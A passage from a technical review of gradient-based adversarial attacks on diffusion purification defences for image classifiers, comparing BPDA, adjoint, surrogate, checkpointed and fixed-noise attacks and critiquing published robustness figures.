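$$\nabla_x L(f(P(x)), y) = J_P(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z = P(x)}.$$

The last factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the purified image, which is easy to compute. The purifier's Jacobian, $J_P$, is harder to handle. It lists how strongly each output value responds to each input value, so for a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million. An exact attack has to multiply by this matrix, but doesn't have to write it out.

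### BPDA: leaving the purifier out

The usual form of BPDA uses the classifier's gradient at the purified image as the gradient at the input, replacing $J_P$ with the identity matrix. Computing this gradient therefore takes no more memory than the classifier needs.

The shortcut is accurate only if a small rise in one input value raises the corresponding output value by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) moved every colour value of an image up or down at random by 16/255, repeated this five times, and compared the purifier's average output with its output for the unaltered image. With diffusion purifiers, many output values shifted in the same direction whether the input value had moved up or down, and some barely shifted, so the identity matrix would be wrong in both cases.

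Wang and colleagues argue that BPDA fails because the identity function approximates a diffusion purifier poorly. Blurring or JPEG compression leaves a clean photograph close to the original, whereas a diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes to it. This difference is weaker evidence than the test with random shifts, because a purifier could change a photograph considerably and still leave small perturbations intact.

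Their attack results fit the explanation fairly well. They made adversarial photographs, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, against a purifier that adds random noise and removes it in three DDIM steps, then tried the same photographs on other purifiers. Against DiffPure, 15.8% of the photographs made with BPDA fooled the classifier, compared with 63.6% of those made with the three-step purifier's real gradient. DiffPure caused errors on 4.8% of the photographs without any attack, so BPDA achieved little. BPDA did much better against a simple averaging filter, where it fooled the classifier 77.6% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the real gradient. SSNI, a diffusion purifier that adjusts the noise to each image, is an exception to the explanation, because BPDA succeeded on 64.0% of photographs against it, a higher rate than against JPEG compression.

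### The adjoint method: solving for the gradient

The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used in DiffPure's original evaluation, treats purification as a continuous process. It is easiest to see for a purifier that follows an ODE, $dx/dt = h(x,t)$. Write $a(t) = \partial L/\partial x(t)$ for the sensitivity of the loss to the image at time $t$. This sensitivity obeys an equation of its own,

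$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} a.$$

The attacker starts at $t = 0$ with the purified image and the classifier's gradient there. A numerical solver then retraces the image's path back to $t^*$, updating the sensitivity $a$ as it goes. For DiffPure's SDE, the solver must also reuse the random draws from the forward run. At any time, it holds only the current image, the current value of $a$ and the record for one network call, so memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier takes.

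Because the solver moves in finite steps, the path it retraces drifts away from the one the image took, and it evaluates $\partial h/\partial x$ at the wrong images. Even a perfect solution would give the gradient of the continuous equation, not of the 100-step program the defender runs. Kang and colleagues add that the method does not apply to purifiers built on DDPM, which are defined in discrete steps.

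### The surrogate process: fewer, larger steps

Lee and Kim proposed the surrogate process as a replacement for the adjoint method. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The attacker therefore keeps $t^*$ the same but denoises in, say, 20 steps of 0.005 instead of 100 steps of 0.001. Twenty steps fit in memory, so ordinary backpropagation works. The attacker then tests the result on the real purifier with all 100 steps.

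This gives an exact gradient, but for a shorter purifier than the one under attack. How much that matters depends on how closely the short version's output matches the long one's. Large steps degrade a random sampler more than a deterministic one. In tests by Li and colleagues, cutting a random sampler from 100 steps to five reduced accuracy on clean images from 90.49% to 68.75%, while a deterministic sampler's accuracy fell only from 93.50% to 92.38%. The five-step random purifier is therefore unlikely to approximate the 100-step one well.

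### Checkpointing: recomputing one step at a time

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient without the memory cost. It relies on the fact that the chain rule can be applied one reverse step at a time. Let $x_K$ be the noised input, $F_k$ the reverse step that turns $x_k$ into $x_{k-1}$, and $x_0$ the purified image. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_k$, then

$$g_k = \left(\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\top} g_{k-1}, \qquad \nabla_x L = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\; g_K.$$

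To get from $g_{k-1}$ to $g_k$, the program needs only the image $x_k$ and the record of a single step. It can throw that record away before moving on:

```
x[K] = sqrt(alpha) * input + sqrt(1 - alpha) * noise
for k = K down to 1:              # purify, storing only the images
    x[k-1] = F_k(x[k])

g = gradient of loss(classifier(x[0])) with respect to x[0]

for k = 1 up to K:                # carry the gradient back
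    out = F_k(x[k])               # run the step again, with recording on
    s   = sum(out * g)            # treat g as a constant
    g   = gradient of s with respect to x[k]
    delete the record of this step

return sqrt(alpha) * g
```

The sum `s` is a programming device whose gradient with respect to `x[k]` is exactly the product in the formula. Software can compute this gradient without building the Jacobian.

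The stored images take up little memory. A CIFAR-10 image in standard precision occupies about 12 kilobytes, so all 101 images from a DiffPure run occupy about 1.2 megabytes. Checkpointing requires extra computation, however, because the program runs every reverse step twice. A checkpointed gradient through 100 steps takes 200 forward calls of the network and 100 backward calls, whereas a 20-step surrogate takes 20 of each.

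The technique was already used to train very deep networks. Kang and colleagues were the first to use it against diffusion purifiers, in their attack DiffAttack. They call their version segment-wise forwarding-backwarding, and each segment is one step. Their code also backpropagates through the noising stage one step at a time, which is unnecessary because noise can be added with a closed formula.

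Kang and colleagues compared DiffAttack's memory use with that of an earlier attack by Blau and colleagues, which recorded the whole computation at once and had been used with only 14 steps on CIFAR-10. With batches of 16 images, the earlier attack's memory use rose in proportion to the number of steps and became too large before 30 steps. DiffAttack's memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps. Kang and colleagues reported that DiffAttack reduced memory use more than tenfold, with comparable running time.

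Even an exact gradient can vanish or explode over so many layers, so Kang and colleagues also added a second loss at intermediate steps.

### Lee and Kim's re-evaluation of DiffPure

Lee and Kim tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images, the same number Nie and colleagues used, with an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. Their PGD attack made 200 updates per image, with perturbations limited to 8/255, and averaged each gradient over 20 runs of the purifier. They purified each finished adversarial image once. They also attacked the ODE version of DiffPure with ten reverse steps, few enough to compute the exact gradient. The table gives their results at $t^* = 0.1$.

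| Purifier | Gradient used in the attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 random steps | BPDA | 81.45 |
| DiffPure, 100 random steps | adjoint | 74.38 |
| DiffPure, 100 random steps | surrogate, 4 steps | 62.93 |
| DiffPure, 100 random steps | surrogate, 10 steps | 50.12 |
| DiffPure, 100 random steps | surrogate, 20 steps | 46.84 |
| ODE version, 10 steps | adjoint | 70.47 |
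| ODE version, 10 steps | surrogate, 4 steps | 36.41 |
| ODE version, 10 steps | exact | 35.96 |

In their main text, Lee and Kim attribute the 46.84% robust accuracy to direct backpropagation, but their appendix shows that it comes from the 20-step surrogate. They never computed DiffPure's exact gradient. Robust accuracy was still falling as the surrogate's steps became finer, so 46.84% may be slightly too high.

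The ODE results are the clearest evidence against the adjoint method, since the purifier and attack are the same and only the gradient differs. The adjoint method overstated robustness by 34.5 points. It also seems erratic. Nie and colleagues' adjoint attack had reduced the accuracy of their own ODE version to 39.86%, far below Lee and Kim's 70.47%. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, so the attacks were not identical, but a 30-point gap suggests solver settings matter a lot.

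For the ODE version, a four-step surrogate was nearly as effective as the exact gradient, as Li and colleagues' accuracies on clean images would suggest. Lee and Kim also tried gradients from the wrong kind of sampler, using five denoising steps. Against a random purifier, gradients from a deterministic sampler left robust accuracy at 46.68%, compared with 44.77% for matching gradients. Against a deterministic purifier, gradients from a random sampler left it at 40.51%, compared with 37.15% for matching gradients. Using the wrong sampler therefore weakened the attack by only two or three percentage points, which helps explain why an approximate copy of the purifier is good enough for a strong attack.

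Lee and Kim found the same pattern in other defences:

- For Yoon and colleagues' purifier, which is short enough for exact gradients, robust accuracy was 66.91% under BPDA and 33.48% with the exact gradient. Croce and colleagues had independently measured 33.7%.
- GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers its output towards the input image, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with a surrogate.
- DISCO, a network that predicts a clean colour for each pixel, fell from 47.18% to zero.
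- SODEF adds a block to the classifier that follows an ODE. Under adjoint gradients its robust accuracy was 57.76%, apparently an improvement on the 53.69% of the classifier alone. Exact gradients reduced it to 49.28%, so the block was making the classifier less robust.

### AutoAttack or PGD

Better gradients also changed which attack worked best. With adjoint gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 70.64% under AutoAttack in Nie and colleagues' test and 74.38% under PGD in Lee and Kim's. With surrogate gradients, it fell to 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. Switching gradients therefore lowered accuracy by seven points under AutoAttack and nearly 28 under PGD. PGD's advantage over AutoAttack grew as Lee and Kim added more noise.

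Part of the difference may come from the number of updates, since PGD made 200 and AutoAttack 100. Randomness is another likely reason, because an image that is misclassified once might be classified correctly the next time it is purified. Kang and colleagues therefore continue to optimise an image after its first misclassification, so that errors become more likely on later runs as well. Later work suggests that the difference is not due to AutoAttack itself, because with more accurate gradients it did about as well as PGD.

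Under the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, the AutoAttack and PGD results were much closer, at 81.70% and 79.45% accuracy. Neither attack lowered accuracy below the 78.58% that Nie and colleagues had reported, so this study's large correction to DiffPure's score applies only to $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

Lee and Kim's results still reverse the comparison with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues had put DiffPure about five points ahead of the best comparable network. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 46.84% accuracy under PGD, more than 16 points below the 63.38% that an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 kept under AutoAttack, the more damaging of the two attacks on that network.

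Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when they used a five-step purifier, which was short enough for exact gradients. The robust accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier fell from 69.03% without purification to 58.24% with $t^* = 0.1$ and 52.97% with $t^* = 0.2$. Another lost only one point at the lower noise level and about four at the higher one. An attacker with good gradients can apparently use the purifier to cause errors that the classifier alone would have resisted.

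The evidence from ImageNet is more limited. DiffPure with a ResNet-50 scored 38.71%, about two points below the original 40.93% and roughly level with the best adversarially trained network in the comparison, at 39.11%. But Lee and Kim had enough compute for only 20 PGD updates there, and they had to replace the 150 steps with a surrogate of at most ten. Kang and colleagues later used gradients through every step and reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 28.13%.

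Lee and Kim advised evaluators to use PGD with EOT rather than AutoAttack, and to backpropagate through the whole purifier if memory allows. If it doesn't, they recommended using a surrogate instead of the adjoint method. Checkpointing has since removed most of the memory problem, but evaluation is still slow. Lee and Kim estimated that a full test of a purifier with just 30 network calls takes almost ten days on one A100 GPU.

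Li and colleagues ran the missing test, using checkpointed gradients through all 100 of DiffPure's steps. With Lee and Kim's settings of 200 updates and 20 gradient samples, they measured a robust accuracy of 45.83%, about one point below the 46.84% from Lee and Kim's surrogate. That gap is smaller than the spread between runs. Doubling the gradient samples gave 45.64% and doubling the updates gave 46.16%, both within the error bars, so more of the same attack evidently would not have lowered the accuracy much further.

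### Faults in earlier checkpointing code

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if rerunning each step reproduces the original result. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argued that faulty gradients in earlier attacks had made diffusion purifiers look stronger than they are. They wrote a gradient module, DiffGrad, to correct the faults, and checked that every image it recomputes is identical to the one from the forward run. One fault they found was that earlier code ignored gradients through guidance terms, which matters only for purifiers that use the input to steer denoising.

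Most earlier attacks averaged the gradient over only 10 to 20 runs of the purifier per update, partly because standard attack code handles the runs one after another. Kassis and colleagues estimated the gradient for one CIFAR-10 image 20 times at each sample size and measured how much the estimates varied. The variation shrank until about 64 samples and then levelled off. DiffGrad processes the runs in parallel, so one update with 128 samples takes about 53 seconds, whereas 128 separate runs at 17 seconds each would take over half an hour. It isn't clear how much the number of samples affects the final score, since Li and colleagues gained nothing by going from 20 samples to 40. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry and makes many updates, so some of the noise probably averages out.

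**Mismatched time steps.** The network takes the current time as an input, so the backward pass has to use the same times as the forward pass. torchsde, a widely used library for SDEs, converts the starting time into its own number format. If the checkpointing code continues with ordinary numbers, rounding produces slightly different times, and the differences add up. Kassis and colleagues compared the gradient for one image with and without a correction. The size of the error, relative to the correct gradient, exceeded 90% from $t^* = 0.03$ onwards and reached 100% at DiffPure's setting of 0.1.

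They conclude from this that the faulty gradient is almost at right angles to the correct one, but that does not follow. Two gradients of equal length with a relative error of 100% are 60 degrees apart, and a faulty gradient close to zero would also have a relative error of about 100%, whatever its direction. An error of this size would still weaken an attack considerably. Kassis and colleagues say only that several earlier attacks probably relied on the library, so the number of published results affected is uncertain.

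**Noise not reproduced.** Each reverse step adds random noise, and rerunning the step draws new values unless the program reproduces the original ones. For plain DiffPure this hardly matters, because the step has the form $F_k(x) = m_k(x) + \sigma_k z$ and the added noise $z$ disappears from the derivative with respect to $x$. The program also starts each recomputation from a stored image, so errors cannot build up from one step to the next. Reproducing the noise matters when a purifier uses random values inside its guidance. DiffGrad records the draws and replays them in every case. It also makes the graphics processor use the same routines on both passes, which removed a relative error of less than one part in ten thousand.

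**A misapplied surrogate.** A correct surrogate takes large steps in both directions. According to Kassis and colleagues, the code for DiffHammer, another attack on diffusion purifiers from 2024, ran the purifier forwards in small steps, stored those images, and then computed gradients as if large steps had produced them. The resulting gradient matches neither process. At DiffHammer's settings, with forward steps of 0.01 and backward steps of 0.02, the relative error was again about 100%.

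Kassis and colleagues measured these faults as errors in the gradient, usually for a single image. They did not measure how each fault alone affected robust accuracy, so their results don't show which fault mattered most.

### How much the corrected gradients gained

To isolate the effect of the gradients, Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure under the original scoring rule, in which each finished adversarial image is purified and classified once. They used AutoAttack with ten updates, 128 gradient samples per update and 256 CIFAR-10 test images. DiffPure scored 48.05% with a WideResNet-28-10, and GDMP scored 19.53%.

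They compared the 48.05% with 62.11% from Liu and colleagues' *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2025), which had also used checkpointed gradients, and attributed the 14-point difference to errors in the earlier backpropagation. The comparison is mistaken because the 62.11% belongs to a purifier that Liu and colleagues had retrained. Plain DiffPure scored 55.96% or 48.93% in their paper, depending on the strength of the attack. The difference is therefore about eight points for the weaker attack and 0.88 points for the stronger one. In a test of 256 images, 0.88 points is about two images, which is within the sampling error of around three points. This comparison gives no good reason to think that Liu and colleagues' gradients were faulty.

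The comparison with the surrogate process contains a smaller error. Kassis and colleagues list Lee and Kim's result for DiffPure as 48.28%, slightly worse for the attacker than their own result, but that figure equals Lee and Kim's average of 46.84% plus the spread of 1.44 points. The figure given for GDMP, 24.53%, likewise equals the average of 24.06% plus the spread of 0.47. Against the averages, DiffGrad did about one point worse than the surrogate on DiffPure and 4.5 points better on GDMP, where its handling of guidance gives it an advantage.

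With these corrections, the single-purification scores for plain DiffPure under strong attacks agree well: 45.83% from Li and colleagues, 46.84% from Lee and Kim, 46.88% from Kang and colleagues, 48.05% from Kassis and colleagues and 48.93% from Liu and colleagues. The five groups used different code and test images, so any remaining faults in the gradients seem to have had little effect on this score.

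DiffGrad did reach its result with less computation, since ten updates with 128 samples each come to 1,280 purifications per image, against 4,000 for Lee and Kim's PGD attack. Its exact gradients were also more effective than a surrogate's when the defence took a majority vote over ten purifications. They reduced DiffPure's accuracy on a WideResNet-70-16 to 39.45%, compared with 43.75% for the surrogate. Kassis and colleagues consider this unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better, although the difference is 11 images out of 256. They report much larger gains over earlier attacks under worst-of-N scores, which count an image as broken if any of several purifications fails.

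## What the purifier's randomness contributes

Checkpointing gives the attacker an exact gradient, but only for one run of the purifier. Each run draws fresh noise, so the defender cleans the adversarial image with noise the attacker never saw. Under strong attacks of this kind, DiffPure keeps 46% to 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Some of that accuracy may come from removing the perturbation, and some from the attacker not knowing the noise.

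### Averaging gradients over many runs

Let $\xi$ stand for all the random numbers drawn in one run, and $P_\xi$ for the purifier that uses them. Attackers who do not know $\xi$ usually try to raise the average loss over all possible draws. EOT, which Athalye and colleagues used against random defences, relies on the fact that the gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[L(f(P_\xi(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\nabla_x L(f(P_\xi(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(f(P_{\xi_j}(x)), y).$$

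The attacker runs the purifier $m$ times with fresh noise, backpropagates through each run and averages the gradients. The random error of this Monte Carlo estimate shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

More runs give a better estimate of the mean gradient direction, but that direction may not work well for any individual run. Suppose an image has two colour values and the purifier has two equally likely draws, with gradients $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. The mean is $(1, 0)$. A small step in that direction raises the loss for the first draw by only 32% as much as a step of the same length along $(1, 3)$, but the step along $(1, 3)$ lowers the loss for the second draw. More sampling doesn't solve this, because the most effective perturbation is different for each draw.

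Whether an attack needs EOT depends on how random the defence is. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated published attacks on five older defences using one gradient sample per update, where the originals had used between 10 and 1,000. After they adjusted the number and size of the updates, the attacks still succeeded at least 96% of the time. PGD makes many updates, which together average out some of the randomness. EOT did help against heavier noise. When the defence added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet photographs, 100 updates with ten samples each produced the attacker's chosen label 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 single-sample updates, which need the same number of gradients.

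Diffusion purifiers are random enough for EOT to matter. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked four of them in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, using 20 PGD updates with exact gradients on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. Two were versions of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion network, one using the random DDPM sampler and the other the deterministic DDIM sampler. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

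| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 1 sample per update | Robust accuracy, 10 samples per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.26 | 69.04 | 55.96 |
| GDMP | 91.80 | 53.13 | 40.97 |
| DDPM version | 85.94 | 60.25 | 47.27 |
| DDIM version | 88.38 | 54.59 | 42.19 |

Using ten samples per update instead of one lowered robust accuracy by 12 or 13 points in every case. It also took ten times as much computation, so a longer attack with one sample per update might have closed some of the gap. In a separate test on the DDPM version, accuracy kept falling as the number of samples rose, but by less and less.

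Randomness also weakened AutoAttack, because its code accepts an image as adversarial after one misclassification, even if most runs of the purifier would lead to the right label. Liu and colleagues changed the code to test each candidate image 20 times and keep the one that was classified correctly least often. DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, almost the same as under PGD.

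The uncorrected 62.11% equals the retrained DiffPure's score under PGD, so it may be the figure that Kassis and colleagues compared with their own. If so, the selection error accounts for about six of the 14 points they attributed to faulty gradients.

### Attacking with the noise known

A fixed-noise attack gives the attacker the exact random numbers that the defender will use. The purifier then becomes a deterministic function, and PGD can follow its gradient without averaging over random draws. Liu and colleagues call this the deterministic white-box setting. They tested it on the DDPM version, which draws noise when it noises the input and again at every reverse step.

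| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27 |
| Noising stage only | 45.41 |
| Reverse steps only | 35.25 |
| Both | 16.80 |

The 16.80% is the DDPM version's score with fixed noise, though later papers quote it as a figure for diffusion purification in general. The DDPM version had scored almost nine points below DiffPure under the ordinary attack, so DiffPure's fixed-noise score might be higher.

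The defence lost about two points when the attacker knew only the noise from the noising stage, 12 when they knew only the noise from the reverse steps, and 30 when they knew both. Either source of noise alone apparently preserves much of the measured robustness. The DDIM version supports this reading. It adds noise only at the start, so an attacker who knows that noise can predict everything else, and against such an attacker it lost almost all its robustness.

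Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers resist attack mainly because they are unpredictable, and that they are often poor at removing perturbations. This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that the initial noise masks the perturbation. The DDIM version adds as much initial noise as the DDPM version, and the noise masks the perturbation equally well whether or not the attacker knows what the noise is. But an attacker who knows the noise can choose a perturbation that the network will fail to remove from that particular noisy image.

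Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found a similar drop in accuracy. They had proposed fixing the random seeds independently of the other group, in a 2023 draft. Their DDPM purifier had 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with one sample per update, 59.3% with 15 samples, and 23.7% with the noise fixed. On ImageNet, where they could feasibly use only BPDA, fixing the noise reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

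Liu and Wei's ordinary attacks were probably too weak, which exaggerates the drop on CIFAR-10. The perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ length of 1.08 without EOT and 1.19 with it, well below the 1.74 the limit allows. Each of the 40 updates moved a colour value by only about a thirtieth of the limit, so noisy steps could easily cancel out. Liu and colleagues used larger steps on a very similar purifier and measured 47.27%, 12 points below Liu and Wei's EOT result.

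### Whether one perturbation can work for every draw

Liu and colleagues also plotted how the loss changes between the clean image and the two kinds of adversarial image, averaged over 128 photographs. The loss rose steeply towards the fixed-noise perturbation and gently towards the one found with EOT. In an adversarially trained network, it stays fairly flat in every direction. An attack tuned to one draw of the noise should do best on that draw, so the plot mainly shows how large that advantage is.

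In an experiment closer to the attacker's real problem, Liu and colleagues restricted the purifier to 128 known sets of random numbers and averaged the gradient over all of them. The attacker knew every possible set but not which one the purifier would use. The loss rose much less than when the attacker faced only one set, which they take as evidence that no single direction works for all sets. However, they tested only one gradient step, scaled to different sizes, and an attack with many updates might find a direction that this test missed.

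Liu and Wei used cosine similarity to measure how much the best perturbations differ. The measure is 1 for perturbations in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles. Two fixed-noise perturbations of the same image, made for different draws, had an average similarity of 0.082. An EOT perturbation had a similarity of 0.17 to a fixed-noise one. Liu and Wei therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises against an average of many purifiers and then uses the result on one of them.

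A rough calculation suggests how much more sampling could help. Assume that the best direction for each draw is the sum of a part common to all draws and an unrelated part of its own. If each direction has length 1, a similarity of 0.082 between draws means that the common part has a length of about $\sqrt{0.082} \approx 0.29$. Even with unlimited samples, EOT would recover only the common part, so its perturbation would have a similarity of at most 0.29 to the best one for a given draw. Real attacks take many steps and use only the signs of the gradient, so the true limit may differ. But most of the gap between 0.17 and 1 probably comes from missing information, which more computation cannot supply.

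### How far purified images move

Nie and colleagues' distance bound does not determine whether purification brings images closer to the clean originals. Liu and Wei measured the distances and found that purification moved images farther away. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64 with DDPM and to 2.81 with DDIM. On ImageNet, it rose from about 3.5 to 17.7. Purification also lowered visual similarity to the originals as measured by SSIM, on which identical images score 1. With DDPM, SSIM fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

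Most of this distance has little to do with the attack. After purification, images with harmless random noise of about the same size as the attack's changes were 3.60 from the originals, almost as far as the adversarial images. This is because the purifier replaces fine detail with different detail. It does bring badly disturbed images closer to the originals, reducing the distance from 8.03 to 5.26 for images with heavy random noise.

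The measurements therefore show that purification does not recover the original photograph, but a purified image can differ from the original in harmless ways and still be free of the attack. Wang and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by mapping how purifiers respond to small changes. Few regions returned to their original values, and many more became smooth areas that shifted in a consistent direction.

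Liu and Wei also tested the idea behind Nie and colleagues' convergence theorem, that purification works by making attacked images as a group resemble clean ones. They compared the groups using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in features extracted by a neural network. Purification brought the groups closer, but the closest match did not give the best defence. A version that skipped the noising stage had a worse FID than DDPM or DDIM but higher fixed-noise accuracy.

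Liu and Wei varied the noise and the input separately to measure how much each moves the purifier's output. When they kept the image the same and redrew the noise, the outputs lay an average of 3.28 from their centre. When they kept the noise the same and varied the image at random within a radius of 1.00, the outputs stayed within about 0.24 of their centre. They put the effect of the noise at about 170 times that of the input. This is a ratio of variances, which are squared distances, so the noise moves the output roughly 13 times as far as the input does.

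### Compression and the genuine part of the robustness

The shrinkage from 1.00 to 0.24 shows that purification does remove something. For any given draw, the purifier maps the clean image $x_0$ to one particular output and pulls nearby images towards that output. Liu and Wei define the compression rate for a perturbation $\eta$ as

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|P_\xi(x_0+\eta) - P_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|}.$$

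A rate of 0.24 would shrink a perturbation of 8/255 to about 2/255. That helps, but an ordinarily trained classifier often makes mistakes even at 2/255, which would explain why fixed-noise accuracy is low but not zero.

Liu and Wei used this reasoning to predict fixed-noise accuracy without attacking the purifier. They purified the clean images and found the smallest perturbation of each purified image that fooled the classifier. The predicted accuracy is the share of images for which this perturbation is larger than the attacker's budget after compression. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at $t^* = 0.1$.

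| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy (%) | Measured fixed-noise accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| DDPM without the noising stage | 0.195 | 40.9 | 34.9 |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6 | 10.9 |

The predictions rank the purifiers correctly and are within about two points of the measured values for DDPM and DDIM. The compression rates come from random perturbations, whereas an attacker looks for those that shrink least, so the predictions should be somewhat too high, and two of the three are. Adding more noise strengthened compression. As DDPM's $t^*$ rose from 0.01 to 0.15, the compression rate fell from 0.552 to 0.201 and fixed-noise accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.3%.

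On ImageNet, the method predicts 42.2% accuracy for a DDPM purifier, which Liu and Wei leave for others to test. But their own fixed-noise attack on an ImageNet purifier left only 29.5% accuracy, even though it used BPDA, which usually overstates robustness. Unless the two set-ups differed in some important way, the prediction is too high.

These results also help explain why random samplers score better than deterministic ones. Li and colleagues had found a gap of less than five points when the attacker had exact gradients but did not know the noise. In Liu and Wei's tests, DDPM leads DDIM by 13 points even with the noise fixed. DDPM's advantage therefore comes from compressing perturbations more strongly as well as from noise that is harder to predict.

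The reverse process does nearly all the compressing, since noising shrinks a perturbation by only about 5%. Liu and Wei explain how it does so with a simple model in which images follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose that images vary along some direction with variance $\sigma_i^2$. One step of size $h$ along the score then multiplies a perturbation in that direction by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

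The perturbation shrinks quickly where natural images hardly vary, meaning $\sigma_i^2$ is small, and stays almost intact where they vary a lot. In measurements on a real diffusion model, perturbations likewise shrank quickly at first and then more slowly, as what remained increasingly resembled natural variation. Purification should therefore remove little of an attacker's change if that change looks like a plausible difference between photographs.

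### The part due to randomness

Liu and Wei split measured robustness into the accuracy that survives a fixed-noise attack, which they consider genuine, and a remainder due to randomness. The size of the remainder depends on the ordinary attack used for comparison. In their tests, it is 48 points against PGD with one sample and 36 against PGD with EOT. It is 30 points in Liu and colleagues' results, which come from a stronger attack.

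To explain the remainder, Liu and Wei propose a geometric model. Around each image, they assume, there is one direction that leads to a misclassification, and changes at right angles to it make no difference. If the classifier's decision boundary lies at distance $\gamma$ along that direction, then a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ succeeds when

$$\cos\theta > \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the perturbation and the harmful direction. The successful perturbations form a cap on a sphere around the image. Different draws of noise put the cap in different places, so an attack that aims at the average may miss the cap for the draw that occurs. Taken literally, the model implies that an EOT perturbation with a similarity of 0.17 succeeds only where a fixed-noise attack would have needed less than 17% of the budget.

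They first tested the model on the classifier without a purifier. For each of 1,000 images, they started from 100 random directions and gradually turned each one towards the adversarial direction. Under the model, accuracy should drop suddenly at the edge of the cap, and for most images it did. Accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the turn from the random direction to the adversarial one. It fell more gradually for images close to the decision boundary, since random perturbations were sometimes enough to fool the classifier.

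The evidence is weaker for purifiers. The remainder fell as attacks became more similar to the fixed-noise perturbation, as the model predicts. But none of the real attacks had a similarity above about 0.2, and the only other point on the curve is the fixed-noise attack itself, where the similarity is 1 and the remainder is zero by definition.

Liu and Wei filled the gap with artificial perturbations, made by mixing the fixed-noise perturbation with a random direction. The remainder again fell smoothly, but real attacks were more effective than artificial ones with the same similarity. Something besides the angle must contribute to their success, so the cap model describes the trend but doesn't fully determine the result.

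### Whether robustness from randomness is real

The two groups interpret the remainder differently. Liu and Wei call it gradient masking, meaning that the vulnerability is still there and the attacker merely lacks a good gradient. Liu and colleagues argue that randomness can really improve robustness, and cite their test with 128 known sets of noise. The disagreement is partly about what the attacker is allowed to know. Let $C(\delta, \xi)$ be 1 if the image with perturbation $\delta$ is classified correctly under draw $\xi$, and 0 if not. Then

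$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\min_\delta C(\delta,\xi)\Big] \;\leq\; \min_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C(\delta,\xi)\big].$$

The attacker sees the noise before picking a perturbation on the left-hand side, but has to pick without seeing it on the right-hand side, and so can never do better there than on the left. The right-hand side is the robust accuracy that matters when the defender keeps the noise secret and purifies once.

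That value therefore lies between the score under a perfect fixed-noise attack and the score under the best ordinary attack. For Liu and colleagues' DDPM version, the measured score is 16.80% under the fixed-noise attack and 41.02% under the ordinary attack, which used 200 updates with 20 samples per update. PGD is not perfect, so even the lower figure may be slightly too high. Part of the 24-point gap is real protection, because no single perturbation works for enough draws. The rest is due to perturbations that exist but that nobody has found. Only this second part can fairly be called "gradient masking", and no experiment so far has separated the two.

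There is a good practical case for counting the protection as real, because a deployed system can draw its noise from a secure source after the image arrives. The attacker then can't learn the noise in advance, which is also the assumption in the usual white-box setting. Liu and colleagues point out that a fixed-noise attack becomes realistic if an attacker learns the seed or starting state of the random number generator, but a defender can guard against that.

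The fixed-noise result is the first reason not to rely on the purifier's randomness. With the noise fixed, more than four-fifths of the images either had a perturbation within the limit that caused an error or were already misclassified because of the purifier alone. A perturbation made for one draw of the noise sometimes works for another, and an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new draw each time. Liu and colleagues' strongest ImageNet attack took about seven days on eight graphics processors for 1,024 images, or roughly 1.3 processor-hours per image. That is a lot of computation for a researcher who needs a reliable average over many images, but it is not much of an obstacle for an attacker who needs only one image to work.

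Earlier random defences also give reason for caution. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled use for it. Gao and colleagues argued that random preprocessing protects a classifier only to the extent that it disrupts the classifier's normal work. Defenders want a model that gives the same answer whatever the noise, because such a model is accurate, but the noise then gives it no protection.

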